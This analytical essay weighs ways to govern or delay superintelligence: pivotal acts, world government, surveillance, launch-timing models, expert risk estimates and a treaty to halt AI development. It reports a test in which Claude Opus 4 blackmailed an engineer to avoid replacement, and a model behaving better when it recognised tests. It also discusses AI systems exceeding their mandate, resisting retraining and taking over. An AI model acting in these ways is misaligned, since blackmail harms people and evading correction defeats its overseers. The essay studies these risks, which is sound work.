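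- The company would need employees who were willing to attack outsiders, and such people would find it hard to trust their partners or, as the company grew, each other.
- Once the company had a powerful AI, its staff would feel pressure to use it before anyone could stop them.
- The AI might be deceptive or misaligned in ways they did not understand.

Critch thinks a company would have better options. Before it reached AGI, it would probably develop other surprising capabilities, which it could demonstrate to influential outsiders who had doubted the danger. Those outsiders could then help regulate the technology. He wants humanity to be able to disable dangerous computers in an emergency, but he does not want AI companies to plan the shutdown.

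He later called his alternative a "pivotal process", in which many people and institutions each make part of the change. For example, states and companies could make the internet much more secure and install devices that disable computers running rogue AI. Each would build its own part, so the world would change gradually and nobody would appear to be seizing control of it.

Yudkowsky replied that this sounds less frightening only because it is vague, since someone would still have to monitor every computer in the world and decide what to do about countries that refused. Another critic feared that the process would be too slow. He expected an AGI to destroy the world within a few years of the first group learning how to build one, and careful projects to already be slower than careless ones. Extra committees could make a careful project safer but increase the danger to the world by slowing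 it further. A reader of Critch's essay made the related point that handing the job to the United Nations is useless if nobody can persuade it to act.

The objection about speed is strong if the process begins only after someone has built AGI. Governments have taken far longer than a few months to reach much easier agreements. But they can start a pivotal process years in advance, whereas a company cannot carry out a pivotal act until it has an aligned AI. The unilateralist's curse also applies, because if several companies planned a pivotal act, the one that most overestimated the safety of its AI would probably go first. A pivotal act makes most sense when there is little time left and very good evidence that the AI is aligned, but a company in a hurry is unlikely to have that evidence.

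### Could people trust a superintelligence with this power?

Tests of existing AI give reasons for caution. In May 2025 Anthropic published a system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, for Claude Opus 4. In one test, the model read fictional emails revealing that a company was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. It tried to blackmail him in 84 percent of runs, even when the emails indicated that its replacement shared its values. Anthropic designed the test to leave the model few other options, so the figure does not show how often it would do this in ordinary use. A few months later, the company's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported that the model recognised many tests as tests and generally behaved unusually well when it did. Good test results may therefore be weak evidence of how a model would behave with real power.

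Newer models may behave better, but the methods for checking them are still incomplete. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) notes that researchers can identify individual features inside commercial models but cannot yet fully explain the models' decisions. Weaker supervisors can only partly oversee stronger models. Nobody has shown how to make a system accept correction when it is capable enough to resist.

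Rost then asks whether people could govern a superintelligence that was at least trying to do its job. In his scenario, it has a limited task, such as monitoring existential risks or verifying a treaty. People can override or dissolve it, and they must renew its authority at regular intervals. He finds that this arrangement still fails four of his six tests for structural reasons.

A single superintelligent agent may lack legitimacy because people don't know its reasons. They may lack the tools to inspect it, which better research could fix, but they may also be unable to understand its reasons even with complete access, which no tool would fix. Another failure is domination. On the theory Rost uses, people are unfree if someone could interfere in their lives at will, even if that person is kind and never does.

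The AI's powers would also tend to grow. Legislatures might give it more work because it did the first job well. In a crisis, it might exceed its mandate and get approval afterwards. The boundaries of its task would be unclear, since most global problems affect one another. The whole system would also depend on one agent. Rost thinks better institutional design might solve these last problems, for example with independent courts to enforce the mandate and several AIs to check one another.

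The checks we use on expert institutions might not work on a superintelligence. Central banks know more about money than most politicians do, but politicians can still see whether inflation is on target, question the bank's leaders and replace them. If one of these checks is weak, the others can make up for it. But every check on a superintelligence would depend on people's ability to judge its work, so they could all fail together. It might also influence the statistics that people used to judge it.

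Rost takes his tests from democratic theory, so one could object that anything much cleverer than people would be bound to fail them. He answers that existing institutions get mixed results on the same tests. Someone who thought humanity would otherwise go extinct might reasonably accept a ruler that fails on legitimacy. But people's inability to correct that ruler is also a safety problem. If the AI's model of what people value were slightly wrong, people might never find out, or might find out too late.

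Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* argues that no singleton could keep its values or its unity for long. As it changed the world, the concepts behind its values would stop matching reality. Its parts would develop interests of their own, with no outside enemy to force them to cooperate. The essay also cites mathematical results, such as Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which limit what a formal system can prove about itself. But a system may keep its values without being able to prove that it will, so these results do not show that a singleton would lose its values. Bostrom thinks a singleton with good enough security technology might be stable forever. If Palladium is right, neither a superintelligent tyrant nor a superintelligent guardian would last.

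### Surveillance and the totalitarian threat

Human institutions would also be dangerous if they had the powers that Bostrom thinks a vulnerable world needs. He imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones. AI screens the recordings for suspicious behaviour and alerts an officer, who can question the wearer or send police or a drone. At $140 per person a year, the system would cost about $1.1 trillion annually for eight billion people, roughly 1 percent of world output.

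The system would make mistakes. Bostrom suggests that after terrorists had destroyed a few great cities, the public might support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. With 800 plotters in the world, that ratio would mean 80,000 innocent prisoners. To stay within that limit, the system could wrongly pick out at most one person in every 100,000.

The surveillance system would also take years to build, while a dangerous discovery could spread online within days. Governments might therefore have to build the system before they needed it and keep it on standby. Bostrom calls this "turnkey totalitarianism", since a later government would only have to switch it on. One safeguard would be to require several independent bodies to approve its use and to show each only the information it needed. Bostrom doesn't reach an overall conclusion about whether the protection would be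 worth the danger. In a discussion of *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, one reader corrects a critic for treating Bostrom as an advocate of positions he only analyses. A commenter also notes that very good vaccines or protective equipment could defend people against an engineered disease without mass surveillance.

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks a world government could be worse than the dangers it was meant to prevent. In a chapter he quotes at Econlib (2008), he estimates a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and last at least a thousand years. Past totalitarian regimes ended through military defeat, as in Nazi Germany, or softened after a change of leader, as in the Soviet Union after Stalin. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* draws on his account.

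Caplan argues at Econlib (2005) that foreign countries make succession difficult for such regimes, because they fall behind their rivals if they shield future leaders from foreign influence, and those leaders may lose faith in the system if they don't. A world government would avoid this dilemma because it would have no foreign rivals. The legal scholar Ilya Somin adds, in the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government*, that people under a world government could no longer escape bad policies by moving abroad. Caplan also fears any technology that solves the succession problem, and an AI ruler that never aged would solve it completely, so his argument counts at least as strongly against a bad superintelligence as against a bad world government.

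A world government might still be worth the risk. If it halved the chance of an existential catastrophe this century, which Ord puts at 1 in 6, the chance would fall by about 8 percentage points. That is more than the 5 percent chance Caplan gives to lasting totalitarianism. But his estimate covers all possible futures, including those without a world government. The chance of totalitarianism would be higher with one, and nobody knows by how much.

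### Decay without competition

A world government might become incompetent rather than cruel. In *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson observes that some systems tend to improve with time, such as life on Earth as a whole and industries with many competing firms. Others tend to decay. Older firms grow more slowly, and large computer programs and legal codes become so tangled that each change makes the next one harder. Empires also rise and fall, but a decaying world government would have no rival to replace it.

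Hanson does not claim to know which kind of system a world government would be. He asks whether a simple design with few links between its parts would be enough to prevent decay. One of his readers suggests limiting it to worldwide threats and basic human rights and leaving almost everything else to smaller units. A superintelligence might avoid some of this decay by rewriting itself, but each rewrite could also change its goals.

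In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson worries more about a competent world government with bad goals than about an incompetent one. He thinks existing forms of government could not manage the whole world and probably would not last long if they tried. He is more concerned about futarchy, a system he favours in some settings, in which people choose measurable goals and prediction markets identify the policies most likely to achieve them. If a world futarchy's goal were to preserve itself and please its residents, it might suppress all rivals while humanity comfortably declined to extinction. Aligning a superintelligence poses much the same problem, since a very capable system could pursue a badly chosen goal.

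### Mutual restraint without a world state

In *Bounding Power*, Deudney proposes "negarchy" as a way to avoid both anarchy, in which nothing restrains states, and a hierarchy that could oppress everyone. States would bind one another through shared laws and strong institutions for arms control, with no single ruler above them. A world government would have no foreign enemies, so its founders could deny it the military machinery that ordinary states can turn on their own people. One of his models is the United States from 1787 to 1861, when power was divided between the federal government and the states. That example is only partly encouraging, because the arrangement ended in civil war.

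The historian Campbell Craig doubts that Deudney's system could solve the nuclear problem. In *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma*, he argues that a government without a monopoly on the weapons of war could not make a nuclear power obey. He also expects undemocratic nuclear states to reject the system because they would see it as American rule.

He supports this with the failure of international atomic control in 1946. American officials had drafted a plan to gradually hand atomic materials and know-how to a United Nations body. But President Truman's advisers feared that the Soviet Union would secretly build a bomb, and the military chiefs said that even a 99 percent guarantee against cheating would not be enough. The Baruch Plan, which Washington finally proposed, let the United States keep its bombs until full inspections were in place and removed the Soviet veto over punishment for violations,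 terms that Stalin would never have accepted.

Craig concludes that only a true world state would be enough, but his evidence suggests that rivals would resist that even more. In 1946 the American and Soviet governments had to decide whether to give up atomic weapons altogether. Later they accepted inspections and limits that left each with enough weapons to respond if the other cheated. Deudney's institutions could begin with similar limits. They would be less likely than a world state to become a tyranny, but for a long time they would leave the great powers able to destroy one another.

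### Who should judge the risks?

Any authority that protects humanity has to decide which outcomes count as catastrophes. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that a small and unrepresentative group has shaped the study of existential risk. They call its outlook the "techno-utopian approach" and trace it to three beliefs:

- **Transhumanism.** There is value in exploring life beyond present human biology, for example as digital minds.
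- **Total utilitarianism.** People should maximise the total amount of well-being, partly by bringing more happy people into existence.
- **Strong longtermism.** In some situations, the best choice is the one with the best expected effects on the far future.

Few people seem to hold all three views. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that an unpopular view may be true, but they think relying on it alone is risky.

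How people define existential catastrophe can change whether they decide to build a superintelligence. On Bostrom's definition, humanity would suffer an existential catastrophe if it lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years but never made much further technological progress. Someone who accepts this has a reason to build a superintelligence, but many other people would not share that reason. Cremer and Kemp also warn of "response risk", the danger that measures against catastrophe do more harm than good. They want researchers to study extinction separately from what makes a future good, and they want democratic deliberation about which risks are worth taking.

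Democratic control could produce bad decisions, but later voters could reverse them. Quick polls would be a poor guide because the wording of a question can greatly change the public's estimate of extinction risk. A frightened majority might also vote for Bostrom's surveillance system. Citizens who had time to hear evidence and question experts would probably judge better. If a few developers instead built their own values into a superintelligence, other people might never get the chance to reconsider them.

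### An AI that enforces a treaty

Rival powers could combine the two approaches by jointly building an AI to enforce an agreement between them. In *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast, American and Chinese AIs design a system called Consensus-1 whose highest priority is to enforce a treaty, whatever later orders or retraining it receives. Each side could rely on such an AI to stop the other from cheating, which could solve the problem that prevented international atomic control in 1946. Unlike New START, the agreement could also continue after one government lost interest.

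The design would still depend on alignment. In one version of the story, one of the two AIs that negotiate the treaty is misaligned, and human inspectors might not notice if it hid something in the enforcer. Two teams that distrust each other would look for different faults, which should help, but they might use similar methods and miss the same faults.

A single superintelligent enforcer would also be hard to correct. If it ignored later orders, neither country could secretly change it, but they couldn't repair a mistake together either. If it accepted changes that both governments approved, a mistake that benefited one of them might remain because that government could refuse to fix it. If the AI's authority expired unless both sides renewed it, as in Rost's design, either side could end the treaty by letting that authority expire.

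Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers a related plan for countries to develop AGI together. If AI then improved very quickly, the first project to build AGI could become powerful enough to be in effect a world government. Forethought tentatively concludes that this possibility favours a project run by several democracies over one run by a company or a single state. The members would have fixed voting shares, so that none could gain power by rapidly creating digital citizens. They would also agree to renegotiate the arrangement after a set number of years, when they understood the technology better.

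Forethought would leave authoritarian countries out of the project's government, partly because the project is less likely to become an autocracy if several democracies control it. But countries outside the project might steal the AI, rush to build their own, or attack. Forethought therefore wants the members to share the benefits and make credible promises to respect outsiders' sovereignty. Outsiders would find it hard to believe such promises from a project that might soon be able to overpower everyone.

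Including China would reduce that fear, but it would give an authoritarian government a share of control over the world's most powerful technology. Either way, the members would need to give the AI enough power to stop a great power from breaking the treaty. An AI with that much power might also be able to overrule the governments that built it.

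## What is gained and lost by putting superintelligence off?

A superintelligence would be much less dangerous if people learned to align it before they launched it. Waiting gives researchers time to do that, but it also leaves humanity exposed to nuclear war, engineered disease and other dangers that an aligned superintelligence might have removed. Whether a delay helps depends on how fast the risk from launching superintelligence falls and how high the other risks are in the meantime.

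### A simple timing model

Bostrom cites a minimal model of this trade-off that Damon Binder published in 2021. In the model, people can launch a superintelligence whenever they choose. A successful launch ends all existential risk, and a failed one is an existential catastrophe. Let m be the background risk per year, p the transition risk if people launched now, and s the yearly rate at which safety research reduces p.

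If people wait one more year, the transition risk falls by about s × p. But there is a chance m that some other catastrophe happens first. That loss matters only if the launch would have succeeded, which has a probability of 1 − p. Waiting is therefore worthwhile as long as s × p is larger than m(1 − p), and the best time to launch is when the transition risk has fallen to

p = m/(m + s)

If the transition risk starts at p₀ and falls exponentially, the best wait is

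t = (1/s) × ln[p₀(m + s)/m]

The chance that humanity survives both the wait and the launch is e⁻ᵐᵗ(1 − p), where p is the risk at launch. The table shows this chance when the launch risk starts at 20 percent and falls at a rate of 10 percent a year. Launching immediately would give humanity an 80 percent chance of survival in every row.

| Background risk per year | Transition risk at the best launch date | Best wait | Chance of surviving the wait and the launch |
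|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 8 years | 84% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 30 years | 96% |
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 37 years | 98% |

Ord's estimates imply a background risk of about 0.08 percent a year from everything except unaligned AI. At that risk level, the best delay would be about 33 years.

Collective action against other dangers raises the chance of survival directly and makes it worthwhile to wait longer before launching superintelligence. If people cut the background risk from 1 percent to 0.1 percent a year and still launched after eight years, their chance of survival would rise from 84 to 90 percent. Waiting another 22 years would raise it to 96 percent. The benefit of waiting longer shrinks once the background risk is already low. Cutting that risk from 0.1 to 0.05 percent a year makes seven more years of waiting worthwhile, but nearly all of the gain comes from the lower risk itself, and the extra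 years add less than 0.2 percentage points.

Treaties and shared defences reduce the pressure to launch a superintelligence before it is ready, so they are useful even to someone who thinks only a superintelligence can make humanity permanently safe.

### If the assumptions are wrong

The background risk may not stay constant. If it starts at 0.1 percent a year but doubles every 20 years as dangerous technology spreads, the best wait falls from 30 years to 22, and the chance of survival falls to 95 percent.

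If the background risk falls instead, it may be best never to launch a superintelligence. With a constant background risk, catastrophe is certain sooner or later, so in this model people should eventually launch any superintelligence that has some chance of being safe. But if a background risk of 0.1 percent a year halved every century, the total chance of catastrophe over all future time would be only about 13 percent. If the transition risk could never be brought below that, launching would be a bad gamble, at least for survival. The case for never launching therefore depends on whether institutions, or the growing wealth in Aschenbrenner's model, can keep lowering the background risk.

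*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) examines which other existential risks could justify building superintelligence sooner. Ord's estimates for natural hazards, nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage and natural pandemics add up to about 0.003 percent a year. The paper's guess is that a superintelligence launched in 2022 would have had a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, falling by one percentage point with each year of alignment research. On those figures, a year's delay reduces the risk from AI by about 300 times as much as it adds from the other dangers.

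The paper finds that new technologies such as synthetic biology and nanotechnology give a stronger reason to hurry, because people might handle them more safely with help from an aligned superintelligence. But the risks from these technologies are largely transition risks themselves, so if weaker AI is speeding up biology, a pause that also slowed that work would delay some of the danger too.

Safety research may also progress much faster or slower than the model assumes. With a background risk of 0.1 percent and a starting transition risk of 20 percent, the results are:

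| Rate at which transition risk falls | Best wait | Chance of surviving the wait and the launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 79 years | 84% |
| 10% a year | 30 years | 96% |
| 50% a year | 9 years | 99% |

If the rate of progress were below about 0.4 percent a year, the best choice in the model would be to launch immediately and accept the 20 percent risk. Research may also reach a limit. If the transition risk could never fall below 5 percent, the best wait would still be about 28 years, but the chance of survival would be 91 percent instead of 96 percent. Nobody has measured the rate of progress, and it affects the answer at least as much as the background risk does.

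### A longer life for people alive today

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* considers a different goal, extending the lives of people who already exist. About 170,000 people die every day, and an aligned superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. He therefore compares developing superintelligence to heart surgery instead of the usual Russian roulette, because a person who doesn't play Russian roulette is safe.

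His simplest calculation compares launching now with never launching. He puts the average person's remaining life at 40 years, roughly the difference between global life expectancy and the median age. With a superintelligence, he assumes that everyone's risk of death would stay at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. One divided by 0.0007 is about 1,400, so people could expect to live another 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, it increases life expectancy when

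(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

If surviving the arrival of superintelligence would raise people's remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, developing it would increase their expected years of life as long as the risk of it killing them was below about 97 percent. This threshold depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If survivors could expect only 60 years, the break-even risk would be 33 percent.

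The version of Bostrom's model in which people choose when superintelligence arrives has the same structure as Binder's, but its background risk is each person's ordinary chance of dying, 2.5 percent a year. This makes the best wait much shorter. If the transition risk starts at 20 percent and falls at a rate of 10 percent a year, people who want the longest expected life should wait less than four months and accept a transition risk of about 19 percent. People who want humanity to survive should instead use a background risk of 0.1 percent a year, which means waiting 30 years and accepting a transition risk of 1 percent.

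Other assumptions lengthen the wait somewhat. If people value each future year 3 percent less than the year before, the best wait in the same example is about two and a half years. The best wait is also longer if people are averse to gambling with their lives. It is longest when the initial risk is very high and safety research progresses at a moderate pace, because fast research is soon done and waiting achieves little when research is very slow.

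Bostrom expects a pause to be most useful after developers can build artificial general intelligence but before they fully deploy it. Until then, safety researchers must work on weaker systems that may differ from the final one. Once they have the real system, they can test it and use it in their research. He imagines very rapid safety progress for some weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then diminishing returns. In many of his scenarios, the best pause lasts from a few months to a few years, and it can be worth speeding up earlier development to reach that stage sooner.

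He also models safety tests that more dangerous systems are more likely to fail. With such tests, a fixed launch date is worse than a rule that allows an early launch after repeated passes and requires further delay after failures. The rule helps only if the people in charge are willing to obey it.

Better medicine would make a longer wait worthwhile, as lower background risk does in the survival model. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 percent within five years, Bostrom thinks it might make sense to delay the launch by 50 years. Most people could expect to live that long, and the delay would add less to their risk of death than a ten-year wait does today.

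These calculations do not measure existential risk as such, because they leave out future generations. In them, everyone dying counts only as the loss of the remaining lives of people now alive. Bostrom says that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and he lists many ways a pause could go wrong. For example, hardware and algorithms might keep improving during a pause and cause a sudden, more dangerous jump when it ended.

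### Future generations

Bostrom reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), where he counted everyone who might ever live. If people could settle other star systems, delaying this would prevent an enormous number of possible lives. But the universe's resources will last for billions of years, so even a delay of ten million years would waste less than 1 percent of them, while extinction would waste them all. He concluded that someone who wants to maximise total well-being should accept a delay of over ten million years to cut existential risk by one percentage point.

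The two papers start from different values, so they do not contradict each other. Even *Astronomical Waste* does not justify an endless delay, since humanity could destroy itself while it waits. For someone who accepts its values, the survival model above is more relevant, and 30 years is almost no time.

Even a modest concern for future generations greatly changes the 2026 results. One reader proposed that people might give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for the sake of everyone who comes later. In the example above, they would wait nearly 11 years instead of less than four months, and the transition risk at launch would be about 7 percent instead of 19 percent.

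The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, accuses Bostrom of adding a "deniability clause" that lets him publish calculations favouring a rapid launch and, if someone objects, reply that they apply only to one moral view. Häggström also says that Bostrom, in his paper, largely ignores what people want apart from their own well-being. Many people care about their descendants, and Häggström expects the average person to refuse a thousand years of life if it came with even a 1 percent chance of an AI apocalypse. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds a superintelligence, and he criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent.

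Readers raised similar objections on LessWrong, and Bostrom answered several. He said he did not endorse the paper's moral view as the whole truth, but thought it could be part of a more plausible view and was worth studying separately. He added that governments also give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now. A critic replied that governments plan decades ahead for climate change and centuries ahead for nuclear waste, and that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if there are none.

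Bostrom's defence of the method is reasonable, since philosophers often work out what follows from a view they do not fully share. But the paper states without qualification that surgery is the right comparison, and a policymaker could easily miss how much the comparison depends on leaving out future generations.

Another reader compared the 97 percent figure with a plan to kill 97 percent of people so that the remaining 3 percent could live for 1,400 years. Life expectancy is the same in both cases, and most people would find the plan monstrous. Yet anyone who cares about humanity's survival should prefer it to a 97 percent chance that everyone dies, because the survivors could rebuild. Bostrom replied that his simple calculation shows only that life expectancy would rise, not that a 97 percent risk is acceptable. He also thinks there may be moral reasons to treat deliberate killing differently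 from allowing technology to advance.

Some readers thought the calculation too optimistic about success, because the owners of a superintelligence might keep its benefits for themselves. They also thought it considered too narrow a range of failures, since a failed launch could leave people in permanent servitude, which might be worse than death. Others complained that the paper does not estimate how likely people are to extend life without superintelligence, through ordinary medical research or by preserving brains until doctors can revive them. Bostrom agreed that progress in either field would make a later launch better, but noted that medical progress against aging has been slow and that very few people choose to be preserved.

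### Pause early or late?

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) questions whether the end of development is the best time to pause. Gan models the period between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that outperforms top human experts at nearly every intellectual task. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance that people permanently lose control. Both numbers are judgements by the AI Futures Project, which makes forecasts about AI, and Gan stresses that they are not measurements.

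In Gan's model, half of the danger comes from running the current AI and half from advancing to a stronger one. A pause stops only the second kind. Pausing early adds little danger because the current AI is still fairly weak, and what researchers learn protects people through all the later stages. Late in the period, the current AI is dangerous to keep running, and a pause has less danger left to prevent. At the usual level of safety research, a pause would do more harm than good after about month 16, since three-quarters of the danger falls in the last three months.

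A 12-month pause at the start, with computing power moved from development to safety research, would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent. A later pause is better only under certain conditions. If safety research became three times as productive by the end of the period and half of what researchers had learned early on became useless, the best time to pause would be month 9, with a risk of 27 percent compared with 30 percent for a pause at the start.

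Gan's model disagrees with Bostrom's less than it seems to. Even the earliest pause it considers would come when AI could do all of its developers' programming, so researchers would already have very capable systems to study. Neither model supports waiting until the most dangerous system is running before slowing down.

Gan also shows that the results depend heavily on how productive safety research is, which is unknown. Suppose a government promises to keep the risk below about 5 percent a month and to delay development by no more than a year, so that a rival cannot catch up. If safety research were less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, the government could not keep both promises on any schedule. Greater safety would also mean less service for users. One of Gan's safest plans puts all spare computing power into safety and leaves customers with no service for 30 months.

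### Engineered disease may come first

All these models treat superintelligence as a possible protection against other dangers, but it can protect people only if it arrives in time. Sotos (2021) argues in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* that engineered disease is the more urgent danger. A superintelligence must excel at everything, including biology, so software that excels only at biology should appear first. People could then use that software to design a deadly microbe before superintelligence arrives.

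Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, supposes that 3,000 biologists know how to end civilisation and that each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing it in any year. Civilisation would then have an even chance of lasting 231 years, or 23 years if there were 30,000 such biologists. Adding a superintelligence no more dangerous than one of the 3,000 would shorten the 231 years by at most 28 days.

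That last result is much weaker than it looks, because superintelligence is unimportant on Sotos's figures only if it is fairly safe or if people are already close to destroying themselves. Sotos also considers a murderous superintelligence with a 5 percent chance of ending civilisation each year, which is as dangerous as 50,000 of the biologists. Adding it to the original 3,000 would cut the 231 years to about 13. The numbers are also illustrative. The 3,000 biologists would create a risk of 0.3 percent a year, about nine times Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics.

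But Sotos has a good reason for wanting defences now. With 30,000 dangerous biologists, the background risk would be 3 percent a year, and in the timing model above it would be best to launch a superintelligence immediately, even at a transition risk of 20 percent. But superintelligence does not exist yet, and if it were ten years away, the chance of catastrophe before it arrived would be 26 percent. Defences that stopped nine out of ten attacks would reduce that ten-year risk to 3 percent and make it worth spending about 19 years making the launch safer.

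Such defences could also lower the transition risk. A hostile superintelligence would still need physical means to harm people, and Sotos points out that it could not instantly produce billions of doses of a virus. Well-protected laboratories, weapons and infrastructure would make its task harder and give people more time to respond, though these protections might not stop it for long.

### Current estimates of the transition risk

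Recent estimates of the danger from advanced AI range from a few percent to more than half. AI researchers' median estimate of 5 percent for extinction or something similar is fairly robust. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that three of four versions of the question in a 2023 survey of thousands of researchers gave that median, and the fourth gave 10 percent. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reports that between 38 and 51 percent of more than 2,700 researchers, depending on the question, gave such disasters at least a 10 percent chance.

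People who specialise in existential risk tend to be more worried. In February 2026, 59 of them gave a median estimate of a 25 percent chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause by 2100. Many entered the field because they already thought the danger was high, so their estimate is weak evidence of what a neutral expert would conclude.

In a lecture in Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Christiano helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and people could no longer stop them. He thought many people would probably die, but his definition does not require extinction. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that the neural network pioneer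 Geoffrey Hinton said at the same event that nobody knows how to keep a superintelligence under control.

Speaking as a private citizen in *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026), Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if companies do not slow down.

| Source | Date | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety, a forecasting group, cited by Gan | 2022 | Takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 | 25% |
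| Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts | 2023 | Extinction or something similar through AI | 5% or 10% (median) |
| AI Futures Project, cited by Gan | 2026 | Permanent loss of control during 18 months of development at full speed | 75% |
| AI Futures Project, cited by Gan | 2026 | The same, if governments cap each company's risk | 40% |
| Christiano, interviewed by Patel | November 2026 | AI takeover within a year | About 10% |
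| Christiano, quoted by Wells | November 2026 | AI takeover within three years if development is as fast as possible | About 50% |

These estimates cover different events and periods, and some include the chance that nobody builds a superintelligence. The transition risk in the timing model is the chance of catastrophe if someone does launch one, so it should be higher than an estimate that includes the chance that nobody does.

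In the timing model, optimists and pessimists disagree much less about the best launch date than about how bad it would be to launch now. With a background risk of 0.1 percent and safety progress of 10 percent a year, it is best to launch when the transition risk has fallen to 1 percent, wherever it started. That takes 16 years if the risk starts at 5 percent and 43 years if it starts at 75 percent. Optimists and pessimists who agree on the pace of safety research should therefore both want to wait well over a decade, if their main concern is humanity's survival.

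The model also assumes that one decision-maker can choose the launch date. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that rivals launch sooner than a single planner would, and that those who most fear a careless rival have the strongest reason to race. A government that cares mainly about its own survival will also accept more danger. If it thinks an enemy has a 1 percent chance of destroying it each year, it should launch at a transition risk of 9 percent, even if the best level for humanity is 1 percent.

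Christiano worries that a company could slow down without delaying anything, because someone might steal its models or methods and continue without it. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Christiano wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them. He thinks fixing security would take at least several months, possibly six to twelve, and admits that few people share his view.

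## Can people agree to hold back superintelligence itself?

Relying on institutions to reduce existential risk means relying on them to stop anyone from building a superintelligence before it is safe. This may be the hardest test collective action has faced. A single country or company could undo everyone else's restraint by building one, and may expect to gain enormously. The unilateralist's curse makes it more likely that someone will, because when many actors can each go ahead alone, the one most optimistic about the result is the most likely to do so.

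### How a halt would work

One of the most detailed plans comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Californian non-profit where Yudkowsky and Soares work. With their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they published MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which they offer only as an illustration because they are not experts in international law. MIRI's governance team published a fuller version that November, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. In 2023, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* had already proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, using principles from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

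MIRI's 2025 agreement would work as follows:

1. The United States and China join first and form a council that runs the agreement. They then recruit as many other countries as possible, with offers of security and access to AI infrastructure and, if necessary, the threat of sanctions.
2. Police and intelligence agencies find the world's AI chips through sales records, compulsory reports, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers. Nobody may keep more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.
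3. The members limit how many arithmetic operations a developer may use to train a new model.
4. Inspectors check whether the chips are training new models or only running existing ones. At first they need constant physical access. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips could later replace some of their visits.
5. Members ban research that would make general AI more capable or make cheating easier to hide. Work on narrow uses, such as self-driving cars, continues.
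6. Members stop selling chips and chip-making equipment to countries that refuse to join. If a country or company still works towards superintelligence, they try diplomacy and sanctions, and then other ways to disrupt the project.

The limits on training have two thresholds:

| Operations used to train a model | Rule |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Developers need approval, accept monitoring and use only approved methods |
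| More than 10²⁴ | Banned |

Under these limits, nobody could legally repeat the training of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, although people could keep using existing models. The 16-chip rule fits the thresholds fairly well. If each H100 does about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take a week to reach 10²², two years to reach 10²⁴ and 200 years to reach 10²⁶.

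The halt could last for decades. MIRI suggests that governments might lift it once alignment researchers have a record of solving problems over many years and experts agree that the researchers' methods would work on a superintelligence. It accepts that governments are not ready to sign the full agreement, and proposes that they build up to it through smaller steps, such as sharing information.

MIRI's paper is vague about the last resort against a state that refuses, but Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* in 2023 that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre with an airstrike. States have used force this way before, as in the 2025 attacks on Iran's enrichment sites, but inspectors then lost track of the uranium. Force is also a realistic threat only against weaker countries. If the United States or China broke the agreement, an attack by the other could start a nuclear war, so the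 two most important members would have to comply mainly because they wanted to.

### What inspectors could find

Large AI projects are easier to find than biological weapons. One Dutch company, ASML, makes nearly all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the chips themselves. Inspectors could therefore count new chips as they leave the factory, much as nuclear inspectors track plutonium. A developer who wanted to complete 10²⁶ operations in 100 days would need about 12,000 H100 chips. These would cost about $360 million and use as much electricity as a small town, so satellite images and power company records would probably reveal them.

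But a training run of 10²⁴ operations, where MIRI's ban begins, would need only about 120 of these chips for the same 100 days. They would cost less than $4 million and fit in one room. Satellites are little help in finding something that small, so the agreement depends on knowing where the chips are.

Governments would also have to find the chips that companies have already bought. Some people expect these to stop mattering soon because new chips will far outnumber them. MIRI replies that the danger depends on the number of hidden chips, not their share of the total. Suppose a country owns the equivalent of a million H100s and inspectors account for 99 percent of them. The missing 10,000 could complete 10²⁶ operations in about four months. Voluntary registration would not be enough either, because China and the United States would each assume the other was hiding chips.

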